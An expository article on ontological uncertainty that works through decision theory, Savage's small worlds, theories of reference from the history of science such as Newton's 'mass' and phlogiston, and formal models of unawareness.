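# Ontological uncertainty: deciding when the categories of a decision may not fit the world

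## Decision problems and the categories they are built from

Ontological uncertainty is doubt about whether the categories someone uses to frame a decision fit the world. Ordinary doubt is about facts, as when a walker has sound categories, rain and no rain, but doesn't know which to expect. A buyer who wonders whether "jade" refers to one kind of stone or several is unsure about the categories themselves, and a test showing that a stone is jade would not resolve that doubt. Philosophers, economists, engineers and AI researchers have all worked on the problem, often under different names. Much of their work starts from decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, organisation or machine that chooses) should act when it does not know what will follow.

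### Options, states and outcomes

A decision problem consists of options, states and outcomes. Options are the things the agent can do. States are the ways the world might be that affect the result but that the agent does not control. An outcome is what the agent gets from one option in one state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates these with a walker who can take an umbrella or leave it at home. The states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are staying dry with something to carry, getting wet, and staying dry with free hands. The states must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is the case.

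The agent then supplies two sets of numbers. A probability between 0 and 1 measures her confidence in each state, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good she takes it to be. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability of the state that produces it:

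$$EU(A) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(A,s)$$

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and U(A,s) is the utility of what option A yields in that state. This simple form assumes that the choice has no bearing on which state occurs. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the walker thinks rain is 60% likely and assigns utilities of 5 to dry and encumbered, 0 to wet, and 10 to dry and free. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

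The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the walker's utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the outcomes would be ranked as before, but leaving the umbrella would now score higher than taking it, 4.4 to 4. So an agent has to settle how much better one outcome is than another, and the usual way to find out is to offer gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. This method takes the description of the prizes as given. If "Bangkok" covered two very different holidays, the figure of three quarters would describe her attitude to some mixture of them,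 and her choices between gambles would not reveal this.

### What an ontology is

An agent's ontology is the set of kinds, properties and states it uses to build its model of the world, and hence its decision problems. The walker's ontology includes rain, wetness and umbrellas.

In philosophy, ontology is a field, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Ontology* describes, to a first approximation, as the study of what there is, and also of the most general features and relations of what exists. *The Relevance of Philosophical Ontology to Information and Computer Science* (Smith 2014) also includes the kinds and structures of objects, properties, events, processes and relations. Computer scientists use *an ontology* to mean something that people make. *Ontology (Definition)* (Gruber 2008) defines it as a set of basic representational elements for modeling a domain. According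 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, computer scientists care less about whether the categories really exist than about whether a program can use them.

Ontological uncertainty draws on both traditions. It takes from computer science the idea that an ontology belongs to someone, who may replace it, and from philosophy the question of whether anything in the world corresponds to it. The encyclopedia's entry on information systems distinguishes two ways an ontology can be wrong. It can include something false, such as a requirement that the Earth be flat, or leave out something necessary, such as a way to represent time.

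### The jade buyer

A dealer offers a buyer a stone for 6. The stone is worth 10 to her if it is jade and 0 if it is glass. For simplicity, her utility rises one for one with money. She thinks the stone is 70% likely to be jade and 30% likely to be glass.

| | Jade (0.7) | Glass (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The stone has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 to her. That exceeds the price by 1, so she buys.

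She then learns that "jade" names two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, and that 80% of jade stones are nephrite. On reflection, she values nephrite at 4 and jadeite at 16. The 80% is a conditional probability, the probability that a stone is nephrite given that it is jade. Multiplying it by the probability that the stone is jade gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for nephrite, which leaves 0.14 for jadeite.

| | Nephrite (0.56) | Jadeite (0.14) | Glass (0.3) |
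|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 4 − 6 = −2 | 16 − 6 = 10 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A jade stone is now worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4 to her on average, and the stone on offer is worth 0.7 × 6.4 = 4.48, so she should not buy it.

The buyer's mistake was to give a single value to the outcome "owning jade", which covered two things she values very differently. She could not have found this by checking her first calculation. Her states formed a partition, her probabilities added up to 1, her arithmetic was right, and the stone is still 70% likely to be jade. The usual precautions would not have helped either. If she had asked how far her confidence in jade could drop before she ought to decline, she would have found that anything above 60% was enough to buy, and felt reassured. An expert's certificate that the stone was jade would have increased her overvaluation from 2.52 to 3.6, because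 she would then have paid up to 10 for something worth 6.4 to her.

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, points out that analysts in statistics and engineering generally compute error bars from the variables in the model, so whatever they left out does not widen the bars. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, trace the same limit to decision theory, which tests whether an agent's beliefs and preferences are consistent with one another and takes the framing of the problem as given.

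Entropy, a measure from information theory, does not show whether an agent's list of states is incomplete. It is the average surprise she should expect given her probabilities. It is zero when she is certain of one state and highest when all the states seem equally likely. The buyer's entropy is 0.88 bits over jade and glass (a fair coin toss has 1 bit) and 1.39 bits over nephrite, jadeite and glass. Learning to tell the two kinds of jade apart raised her entropy, even though she knew more, because entropy covers only the states on her list.

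Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is the average extra surprise from relying on the approximation when the other distribution is the true one, and it is zero when the two agree. If 70% is the correct figure for jade, the first buyer's divergence from the truth over her own two states is zero. Over the three states it is undefined, because she has no probability for nephrite. A buyer who knew of both minerals but wrongly thought them equally common would have a divergence of 0.19 bits. She would also buy, because the average of 4 and 16 is 10.

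### Five situations

Before the buyer hears about the two minerals, her only conscious doubt is about **which listed state is actual**. She takes the stone to be either jade or glass, she knows what each would mean for her, and a test could tell her which it is.

She is also in a state of **unawareness**. Nephrite has no place in her thinking, so she gives it no probability at all, whereas a buyer who gives it a probability of zero has considered it and ruled it out. Unawareness can occur even when the categories are sound. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who considers releasing a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and overlooks the possibility that the moth will eat native plants. The conservationist has sound categories in "moth", "cactus" and "native plant" but misses a possibility built from them. Economists and philosophers have constructed formal theories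 of unawareness and of how beliefs should change when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility.

**Ontological uncertainty** begins when the buyer suspects that "jade" may not name a single kind of stone, perhaps because she has noticed that dealers price similar stones very differently. Fauriat describes this as doubt about whether X, "as I have defined it, is the right object to look at". She may not know what should replace the category, in which case she cannot draw up a better table.

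But she may also be considering both the one-kind and the two-kind account without knowing which is true. She can then calculate an expected value, provided she has settled what the stones would be worth to her under each. If she gives each account a probability of one half, the expected value is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4.48 = 5.74, and she declines. Any probability above about 40% for the two-kind account is enough to stop the purchase, so even a moderate doubt can change what she ought to do. This is evidence against Fauriat's broader claim that doubt of this sort cannot, strictly speaking, be treated formally. He would reply that the calculation is itself a frame, since it assumes that no third account is correct. That is true, and his claim remains strongest where the agent has no rival account to consider.

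The buyer faces an **ontological crisis** once she accepts the two-mineral account, because her goal gave a value to jade and her new list of basic kinds contains nephrite and jadeite instead. The term comes from work on artificial agents. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) applied it to an agent whose goal may have no definite meaning in a new model. The buyer may have no factual question left, but she still cannot fill in the second table until she decides what each mineral is worth to her. The example leaves out this step with the words "on reflection". Her old value of 10 for jade does not favour any particular answer. If she liked the stone for its look, she might keep 10 for both minerals and buy as before. If she decides that she only ever meant nephrite, and gives jadeite nothing, the expected value is 5.6 and she declines. If she only ever meant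 jadeite, the expected value is 1.4.

**Doubt about what is valuable** can remain after all of that, and can also arise without any change of ontology. The buyer may know the mineralogy and what nephrite is, and still be unsure whether to value it at 4 or 8. With jadeite at 16, she should buy if nephrite is worth more than about 6.7 to her, so she should buy at 8 but not at 4. She might also have wondered at the outset, without thinking about minerals, whether jade deserved 10 or only 8. In both cases the thing she is unsure how to value is still on her list of kinds, whereas in a crisis the thing she valued has dropped off it.

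### Where writers use the labels differently

"Ontological uncertainty" has no settled meaning across fields. In work on automated driving, *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) defines it as complete ignorance, in a model, of some relevant aspect of the system, the "unknown-unknown", which is called unawareness above. The paper proposes measuring it by conditional entropy, the surprise that remains about the system for someone who knows the model. For the jade buyer this is 0.51 bits, the average surprise left about the mineral once she knows whether the stone is jade or glass. Only someone who already has the three-way list can compute it, so the measure suits an outside examiner better than the agent whose model is at fault. Fauriat defines ontological uncertainty in terms of whether variables and categories are adequate, but several of his cases are also omissions. For example,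 financial risk models before 2008 never generated a scenario in which mortgage pools failed together. Lane and Maxfield, who study innovation, distinguish ontological uncertainty from "truth uncertainty" and "semantic uncertainty".

Philosophers often classify uncertainty differently. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, sort doubts by whether they concern what is the case, what is possible or what is desirable. They call doubt about which state is actual "state uncertainty", and doubt about how to draw up a complete list of states "state-space uncertainty", with unawareness as its extreme. An agent faces "option uncertainty" when she does not know precisely what an option would bring about in a given state. The jade buyer's problem is option uncertainty if she keeps her two original states and treats the result of buying jade as unsettled.

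Bradley and Drechsler argue that converting one kind of uncertainty into another in this way makes it more severe, meaning that the agent has less to base a precise judgement on. In the jade case, the buyer's uncertainty would have become much more severe if she had not been given the figure of 80%. She would have had three states and no good reason to divide her 70% between nephrite and jadeite in any particular way.

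"Unawareness" can mean more than lacking a concept. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection, so a gemmologist who forgets about nephrite at the market stall is unaware of it. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect other names for similar ideas, including "unforeseen contingencies", "unknowledge" and "bolts from the blue". The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory distinguishes agents who suspect they have missed something from those who do not. That suspicion resembles ontological uncertainty, though an agent can think her list of possibilities is too short without thinking that any item on it is misconceived.

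De Blanc calls the agent's whole model its ontology, and uses "crisis" only for the trouble that a new model causes for a goal. The online forum LessWrong also applies "ontological crisis" to people, such as a believer who loses faith in God. Doubt about value has at least three names. Bradley and Drechsler use "ethical uncertainty" for doubt about the value of anything that matters to the agent, including the price of a stone. As Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in *Introduction*, report the usage, "moral uncertainty" is doubt about what one morally ought to do, all things considered, while "normative uncertainty" also includes doubt about which theory of rational choice is correct.

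## 1950 to 1980: small worlds, and terms whose theories failed

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave decision theory much of its modern form. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), he defined a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. Nobody can draw up such descriptions for a real decision, so people use a "small world", a short list of coarse states that stands in for the "grand world", where every difference counts. Savage worried about this shortcut and tried to work out when the short list is good enough.

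### The omelette

In Savage's example, a cook takes over making an omelette when five good eggs are already in the bowl. The cook must either use a sixth egg, which may be rotten, or throw it away.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
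| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

Each column covers many ways the world might be. Savage forms a small world from a larger one by ignoring differences between states, so every small-world state is a set of larger-world states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen has two states, good and rotten. The full dozen has 2¹², or 4,096, states, and "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 of them.

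The cook in Savage's example can always add detail to his decision problem. If he doesn't know whether one rotten egg ruins an omelette, he needs four states instead of two. If a ruined omelette would leave him wondering what to eat, "break it into the bowl" becomes several plans, one with toast as the fallback and another with a restaurant. If he kept adding detail, he would eventually have to choose a single plan for the rest of his life, covering every contingency. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. They have to limit the problem first. Savage had no rule for where to set the limits, and doubted that anyone could state a complete one.

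The way a small world divides up the possibilities can change which act is best. Suppose the sixth egg is 90% likely to be good. The cook values a six-egg omelette at 10, a five-egg one at 8 and no omelette at 0, and he subtracts 1 for washing a saucer or wasting a good egg. Breaking the egg into the bowl with the others scores 9, breaking it into a saucer first scores 8.8, and throwing it away scores 7.1, so he uses the bowl. Then he remembers that there may be nothing else to eat in the house. If he gives that a 50% chance and values going hungry at −10, losing the omelette is worth −5 to him on average. The bowl's score falls to 8.5, below the saucer's 8.8, so he uses the saucer.

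Extra detail can matter even when the agent doesn't care about it for its own sake. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who wants a moth to eat an invasive cactus and doesn't care about droughts. She may still need to think about droughts, because she can judge how likely the moth is to eat the cactus by considering dry and wet years separately.

Savage treated the outcomes in a small world as gambles in the grand world. In his example, Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping a thousand dollars. The value of each option is uncertain, even though all three look like sure things. The convertible's value depends on whether Jones gets his holiday somewhere warm, and the cash's value on whether someone in his family falls ill. The proper utility of a small-world outcome is therefore its expected value in the grand world. Savage proved that this figure always works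 as a utility if the person's small-world choices agree with her grand-world preferences and pass his consistency tests. The cook's first figure for losing the omelette was not such an average, and neither was the jade buyer's 10 for "owning jade". So the result applies only to people whose valuations already account for the differences their lists omit.

### Probabilities that do not carry over

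Savage found no matching guarantee for probabilities. In his theory, a person's bets reveal her probabilities. If she would rather have a prize that comes with rain than the same prize if it snows, she thinks rain is more likely. The inference fails if the prize is worth more to her in the rain. Let h be the better of two prizes and g the worse, P(B) the grand-world probability of an event B, and E the expected value in the grand world. The probability Q(B) that her bets reveal is then

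$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{E(h-g \mid B)}{E(h-g)}$$

The fraction compares how much better h is when B happens with how much better it is on average.

Suppose Jones thinks a hot summer and a cool one equally likely. A convertible is worth 3 to him in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one, so 2 on average. When he bets for the convertible or nothing, he will act like someone who thinks a hot summer is 0.5 × 3/2 = 75% likely. Those bets are consistent with one another and with what he wants. But he would make a mistake if he used the 75% in another decision. For example, he would pay up to $75 for a ticket that returns $100 in a hot summer, when the ticket is worth only $50 to him.

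Savage thought people seldom make this mistake. Lotteries are safe, because the number on a winning ticket does not affect what a car is worth to the winner. But to check a less obvious case, Jones would need the grand-world values, which he uses the small world to avoid working out. Savage admitted that he had no practical test and called this "ground for caution".

Later writers drew different lessons. Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, agrees with Savage that the theory is valid only in small worlds, which he defines as those where it is always feasible to look before you leap, and argues that people need a different theory elsewhere. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) rejects Savage's ideal that everything left out of a model has already had its effect on the choice. It accepts that more thought can overturn a decision, and recommends enlarging the small world as time allows.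 One objection is that such an agent could in principle accept two bets, one before and one after further thought, that together guarantee a loss. The paper answers that nobody who has committed to the first bet would take the second.

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) measures the size of a world relative to the decision maker, dividing the number of possible states by a number for the decision maker's memory capacity. When the ratio is large, the best policy in some settings is to ignore certain states and learn about the rest, which is never best when the ratio is small. This supports using short lists of states, but Savage shortened his lists by merging states and left none out. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued that Savage's case relies on assumptions about preference that experiments have refuted. If people do not have settled preferences over the grand world, a small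 world has no such preferences to match. Richard Jeffrey's theory, the main rival to Savage's, does not need a most detailed level of description.

### Frameworks and translation

In Savage's scheme, a coarse state is always a set of finer ones. "Rotten" may cover many kinds of egg, but in every complete description of the world the egg is either rotten or not. Chemists in 1770 believed that burning wood released a substance called phlogiston, so one of them might have listed "the wood loses phlogiston" as a state. There is no such substance, so that state never occurs, and adding detail would not have repaired his list. Philosophers of science were studying such cases in the same decades.

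In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), the logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap separated questions that people ask within a framework of categories from questions about the framework itself. Once people have accepted the everyday language of things, observation can answer questions of the first kind, such as whether there is a white piece of paper on his desk or whether unicorns are real. Carnap argued that philosophers could never settle whether the world of things as a whole is real, because to be real in the scientific sense is to be an element of the framework. In his view, people can only make a practical choice about whether to use the framework. The jade buyer could ask whether a stone was jade, but her categories gave her no way to ask whether jade was one mineral. A mineralogist can ask that and settle it in a laboratory, so some doubts about a framework become ordinary factual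 questions in a richer one.

W. V. Quine, Carnap's friend, denied that the line was sharp. He thought people revise their categories for the same reasons they revise their other beliefs, so that their beliefs as a whole are simpler and fit experience better. Many philosophers consider his criticism decisive, but Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that it does not affect Carnap's central points.

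Quine also doubted that there is always a fact about what a word refers to. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage of a rabbit". Each translation fits everything the speakers do if the linguist also adjusts the translations of their words for counting and sameness, so Quine concluded that none is uniquely correct. This indeterminacy matters little to a decision maker, because anyone who buys a rabbit also gets its undetached parts and its stages. But a buyer can get nephrite without jadeite, so a purchase of jade can depend on which one the word covers. Much later, researchers looked for mathematical conditions under which two models must share a category.

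Thomas Kuhn argued in the 1960s that scientific words change their meaning when one theory replaces another. Physicists often derive Newton's laws from Einstein's by assuming low speeds. In a passage that Norton quotes in *Meaning spaces*, Kuhn calls this derivation spurious. The results look like Newton's laws, but they are special cases of relativity, and "mass" in them is Einstein's concept. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn describes how historians keep finding passages in old scientific texts that make no sense. Earlier readers had tended to ignore these passages or blamed them on mistakes.

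Paul Feyerabend went further in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), arguing that a new general theory completely replaces the old one's ontology. One of his examples is impetus, the inner force that medieval physicists thought kept a thrown stone moving. Its size matches that of momentum in Newton's physics. But in Newton's physics a body in steady motion needs no force to keep it going, so nothing in the theory can be impetus.

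### Newton's "mass"

Before Einstein, physicists believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity. They also believed that its mass is the same for every observer, however fast the observer is moving. In special relativity no single quantity does both jobs. Rest mass, written m₀, is the same for everyone, but multiplying it by velocity does not give the momentum. Relativistic mass, written m, does give the momentum, but it depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer. The two are related by

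$$m = \gamma m_0, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where v is the body's speed and c the speed of light. At 30 km/s, roughly the speed of the Earth around the Sun, γ exceeds 1 by about 5 parts in a billion. For an object with a rest mass of one tonne, the difference is 5 milligrams. At 60% of the speed of light γ is 1.25, and the difference is 250 kg.

The philosopher Hartry Field asked, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), whether Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass or relativistic mass. Both fitted what Newton measured. He believed that momentum is mass times velocity and that mass is the same for all observers, and he had no reason to prefer either belief, though in relativity no single quantity satisfies both. It would be arbitrary to say that he meant rest mass and was slightly wrong about momentum, or that he meant relativistic mass and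 was wrong that it is the same for all observers. It would be stranger still to say that he was talking about nothing, given how much of what he said was right. Field's answer, as summarised in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Newton's word "partially refers" to both.

Under Field's revised definition of truth, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on every candidate meaning, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "A body with more mass takes more force to accelerate" is true on both readings. "Mass is the same for every observer" is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass, so as Newton used the word, the sentence was neither true nor false. The ambiguity went unnoticed for two centuries because, at the speeds people dealt with, both readings led to the same result in any test they could run.

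Physicists have since narrowed the meaning of "mass". Brown's *On the concept of mass in relativity* (2007) reports that "relativistic mass" had been in decline for fifteen years and that "mass" increasingly meant rest mass, partly because particle physicists use it that way. Einstein wrote in a letter that it is not proper to speak of a moving body's mass in the relativistic sense. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* cites a dispute over how to translate the rest of Einstein's advice.

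Field's list of two candidates depends on which of Newton's beliefs one takes as central. Petkov notes that in 1905 Einstein defined a "longitudinal" mass and a "transverse" mass, for forces along and across the direction of motion. By the modern definition of force, longitudinal mass is γ³m₀, or about 1.95 times the rest mass at 60% of light speed. Anyone who thinks of mass mainly as resistance to a push therefore has a third candidate. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that nothing settles which assumptions define a theoretical term, but argues that this is normally harmless because the term normally refers to the same thing whichever assumptions one chooses. "Mass" is an exception because two central assumptions turned out to describe different quantities.

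### Dephlogisticated air

According to the phlogiston theory, burning wood gives off phlogiston, and a fire in a closed vessel goes out when the air can hold no more. In the 1770s the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury (mercury oxide) and obtained mercury and a gas, now called oxygen, in which things burned unusually well. He reasoned that the calx had turned into metal by drawing phlogiston out of the air, so he called the gas "dephlogisticated air".

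Priestley reported that mice lived well in "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without its phlogiston, and that his own chest felt "light and easy" after he breathed it. These reports seem to be true of oxygen, even though phlogiston doesn't exist and so the phrase seems unable to refer to anything. Kitcher, in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978), proposed that the phrase referred to different things on different occasions. It referred to the gas in front of Priestley when he described the mice, but to nothing when he argued that heating the calx must leave dephlogisticated air behind, because that argument relied on the definition of phlogiston as whatever burning gives off.

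Kitcher traces each use of a term back to an event that fixed its reference, either a definition or an encounter with a sample. A historian picks the event that makes best sense of what the speaker said and inferred. Kitcher illustrates this with a millionairess, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires an impostor to lead her public life. When a neighbour promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia, the name refers to the millionairess, but when a neighbour says that Eustacia has invited them skiing, it refers to the impostor. Using one name for both causes no trouble as long as everyone assumes there is only one woman.

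Kitcher meant this as a reply to Kuhn and Feyerabend. If historians can translate old texts one use at a time, or at least list the candidates for each use, then scientists on either side of a revolution can still state their disagreements. Kitcher and Field both allow a word to be linked to more than one thing, but for Field a single use of "mass" is undecided between two quantities, whereas Kitcher usually expects each use to have one referent or none. Kitcher's method is demanding because the interpreter must work out what the speaker was thinking each time. Theories of reference still face a problem that Hao describes in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*. If descriptions alone fix what a term refers to, too many old terms fail to refer, and if causal contact alone fixes it, almost none do. Hao's own theory combines descriptions and causal contact.

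### Three fates of a category

These cases suggest that when a new theory arrives, an old category is **kept** if the new ontology contains one thing that the old term picked out, **split** if it contains several, and **dropped** if it contains none. Each outcome has a different effect on a preference stated in the old terms.

A preference does not need to change if its category is kept under a new name. Phlogiston chemists used "inflammable air" for the gas that metals give off in acid, which Kitcher identifies as hydrogen. A balloonist who wanted inflammable air for its lift could replace the old name with the new one and leave all his utilities unchanged. The exception is when two categories are merged, because the preferences attached to them may conflict. *Carving joints into nature* (Dubova and Goldstone, 2023) lists both lumping and splitting categories among the ways scientists revise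 an ontology. The Swedish chemist Carl Scheele called oxygen "fire air", and it was also known as "dephlogisticated air". A customer willing to pay more for fire air than for dephlogisticated air would have had two prices for the same gas, and would have had to give up at least one of them.

When a term splits into different readings, a preference stated in that term is left with gaps. Field's rule for truth has a natural counterpart for choice, which is to prefer one option to another if it is at least as good on every reading of the old term and better on at least one. Suppose a carrier has agreed to accept any cargo with a mass below 1,100 kg in flight. A crate with a rest mass of 1,000 kg qualifies on both readings at 30 km/s. At 60% of light speed, it qualifies by rest mass but not by relativistic mass. The agreement doesn't settle whether the carrier must take it, because the people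 who drew it up had no reason to choose between the readings.

The rule's result depends on which readings are listed. The jade buyer should decline the stone if she meant only nephrite all along, and also if she meant only jadeite, so under the rule she should decline if those are the only readings listed. But she may have meant "jade" to cover both minerals, in which case she should buy. If she adds that reading, the rule no longer favours either choice.

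When a category is dropped, a preference that depends on it may no longer rank any options. A physician who judged treatments by how much phlogiston they removed from a patient's air would find, on the new theory, that they all removed none and so were tied. But if he had ordered dephlogisticated air because he had seen it help Priestley's mice, then on Kitcher's account he was referring to oxygen, and his preference survives.

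A ranking can even remain useful after the property it ranked turns out not to exist. A medieval gunner who wanted the shot with the most impetus would choose the same shot if he ranked them by momentum, although Newton's physics has no place for impetus. He loses his explanation of why the ranking matters, but if he wanted impetus only because it did more damage to walls, ranking by momentum works just as well.

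An agent often has to act before anyone knows what will become of a category. Chang notes in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that even Kitcher, who argues that chemists were right to abandon phlogiston, grants that it at first fitted the evidence about as well as Lavoisier's oxygen theory did. Kitcher's case rests on evidence from the 1780s, mainly weights indicating that burning substances absorb something from the air. A physician ordering dephlogisticated air in 1775 could not have known this, and would have done better to identify the gas by pointing to Priestley's bottle than by giving the definition.

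## Since 1998: agents that lack a concept, and how belief should change when they gain it

A physician in 1775 could not have thought oxygen unlikely, because he had no concept of it. Economists wanted to model people in his position, since unforeseen possibilities could keep people from writing the contracts that economic models predict. In 1998 three of them proved that the usual mathematical model of knowledge cannot represent such a person. Later researchers either changed the model or disputed the conditions behind the proof. Others asked how a person's probabilities should change when he gains the missing concept.

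### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

The usual model starts from a set Ω of all possible states. An event is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of states in which it rains. For any event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of it. ¬ means "not", so ¬K(E) is the set in which she does not know E. K(E) and U(E) are events too, so the agent can know, or fail to know, facts about her own knowledge.

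Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, placed three conditions on unawareness:

- **Plausibility**: an agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- **KU introspection**: she never knows that she is unaware of E in particular. In symbols, K(U(E)) = ∅, the empty set.
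- **AU introspection**: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

Their example is a man who has a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will rule out the driveway he has planned. He does not know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know about them. He may well suspect that he has overlooked something, and KU introspection rules out only that he knows what it is.

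Now suppose that the agent knows every tautology. A tautology is true in every state, so this amounts to K(Ω) = Ω. It follows that she is unaware of nothing:

$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K \neg K(U(E)) = \neg K(\Omega) = \varnothing$$

AU introspection implies that an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it. Plausibility, applied to the event U(E), then implies that she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. But KU introspection makes "she does not know that she is unaware of E" true in every state, and in the model she knows whatever is true in every state. This is a contradiction, so there is no state in which she is unaware of E.

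Weaker assumptions about knowledge give results that are almost as bad. If the agent knows whatever follows from what she knows, then she knows nothing in any state where she is unaware of something. If we assume only that she knows simple tautologies about the things she is aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains", then in each state she is either aware of everything or unaware of everything.

Dekel and colleagues use a story about Sherlock Holmes to show what goes wrong. After a quiet night, Holmes infers that nobody broke in, because a human intruder would have made the dog bark and a canine intruder would have made the cat howl. Watson also hears nothing, but he does not draw that inference. The model has three states: a human intruder, a canine intruder and no intruder. When there is no intruder, Watson still considers all three possible. He does not know that there was a human intruder,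 does not know that he does not know, and so on at every further level, so he seems unaware of the possibility. This is true of him only in the state with no intruder, so in the model "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "there was no intruder" are the same event. Watson is aware of the possibility that there was no intruder, so he counts as aware of his own unawareness, which AU introspection rules out.

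They trace the trouble to two assumptions. The first is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second is that the agent's knowledge and awareness of a statement depend only on the set of states in which it is true. They see good reason to give up the first assumption, because the modeller uses states to describe both the world and what the agent has in mind. In the states that the physician of 1775 had in mind, "there is oxygen in this bottle" should be neither true nor false.

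### Disputing the proof and repairing the model

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but deny that it rules out standard models. They distinguish "real" states, which represent situations the modeller wants to describe, from states included only to specify what the agent knows. For example, a model of rational people who doubt one another's rationality has to include states in which they are irrational, even though the modeller doesn't predict that anyone will be. The arguments for the three conditions are about real states, but the proof works only if they hold in every state.

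The conditions give a reason not to impose them at every state. To represent an agent who does not know that a claim is true, a modeller normally includes a state in which the claim is false. AU introspection and plausibility together imply that an unaware agent does not know that she does not know that she is unaware. So the model needs a state in which she does know that she is unaware, and KU introspection must fail at that state. Fritz and Lederman construct a model with three states, one of them real. At the real state, all three conditions hold and the agent knows every tautology, but she is still unaware of an event.

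They then prove a new impossibility result, which needs only one real state. Many researchers assume that anyone aware of "not E" is aware of E, and that anyone aware of "E and F" is aware of both. Suppose an agent is aware of some event E. As a set of states, E is identical to "E and Ω", so she is aware of Ω. She is then aware of the empty event, because Ω is its negation. But the empty event is identical to "the empty event and F" for any event F, so she is aware of every event.

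Fritz and Lederman avoid this result by denying that awareness of a conjunction always brings awareness of its parts. In a standard model, "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" is the same event as "there is a sheep and there is no sheep", since neither is ever true. A shepherd could conceive of the contradiction about sheep without having the concept of a black hole. This preserves the standard model, but someone who wants to know which concepts the shepherd has may think that a model should distinguish the two contradictions. Their approach can also represent an agent who knows that she is unaware of something, but not what it is. The jade buyer is in a similar position when she suspects that her category is wrong but has no replacement.

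In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper changed the model instead, using a separate set of states for each vocabulary. Three basic facts, p, q and r, give eight vocabularies, from one that expresses nothing to one that expresses all three. Ordered from poorer to richer, they form a lattice. A state in the richest set settles all three facts, while a state in the set for p and q settles only those two. Each richer state corresponds to a poorer one, found by deleting the facts that the poorer vocabulary cannot express. The eight sets contain 27 states in all. The fact r is true in nine of them, false in nine, and cannot be expressed in the other nine.

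Even when the true state is a rich one, the agent may consider only poorer states possible, and she is unaware of r if those states cannot express it. "Not r" now covers only the nine states in which r is false, rather than everything outside "r". This blocks the 1998 proof, because the event "she does not know that she is unaware of E" now contains only the states that can express E, rather than every state. She knows that event only if she is aware of E, so the chain of steps ends with U(E) ⊆ U(E), which is trivially true, instead of with the empty set. All three conditions hold, and the agent still knows every tautology that she can express.

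The lattice also allows people to have different vocabularies. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, the owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, while a buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. The two can trade because each has missed something the other has noticed. In standard models, purely speculative trade of this kind cannot occur when it is common knowledge that everyone is rational.

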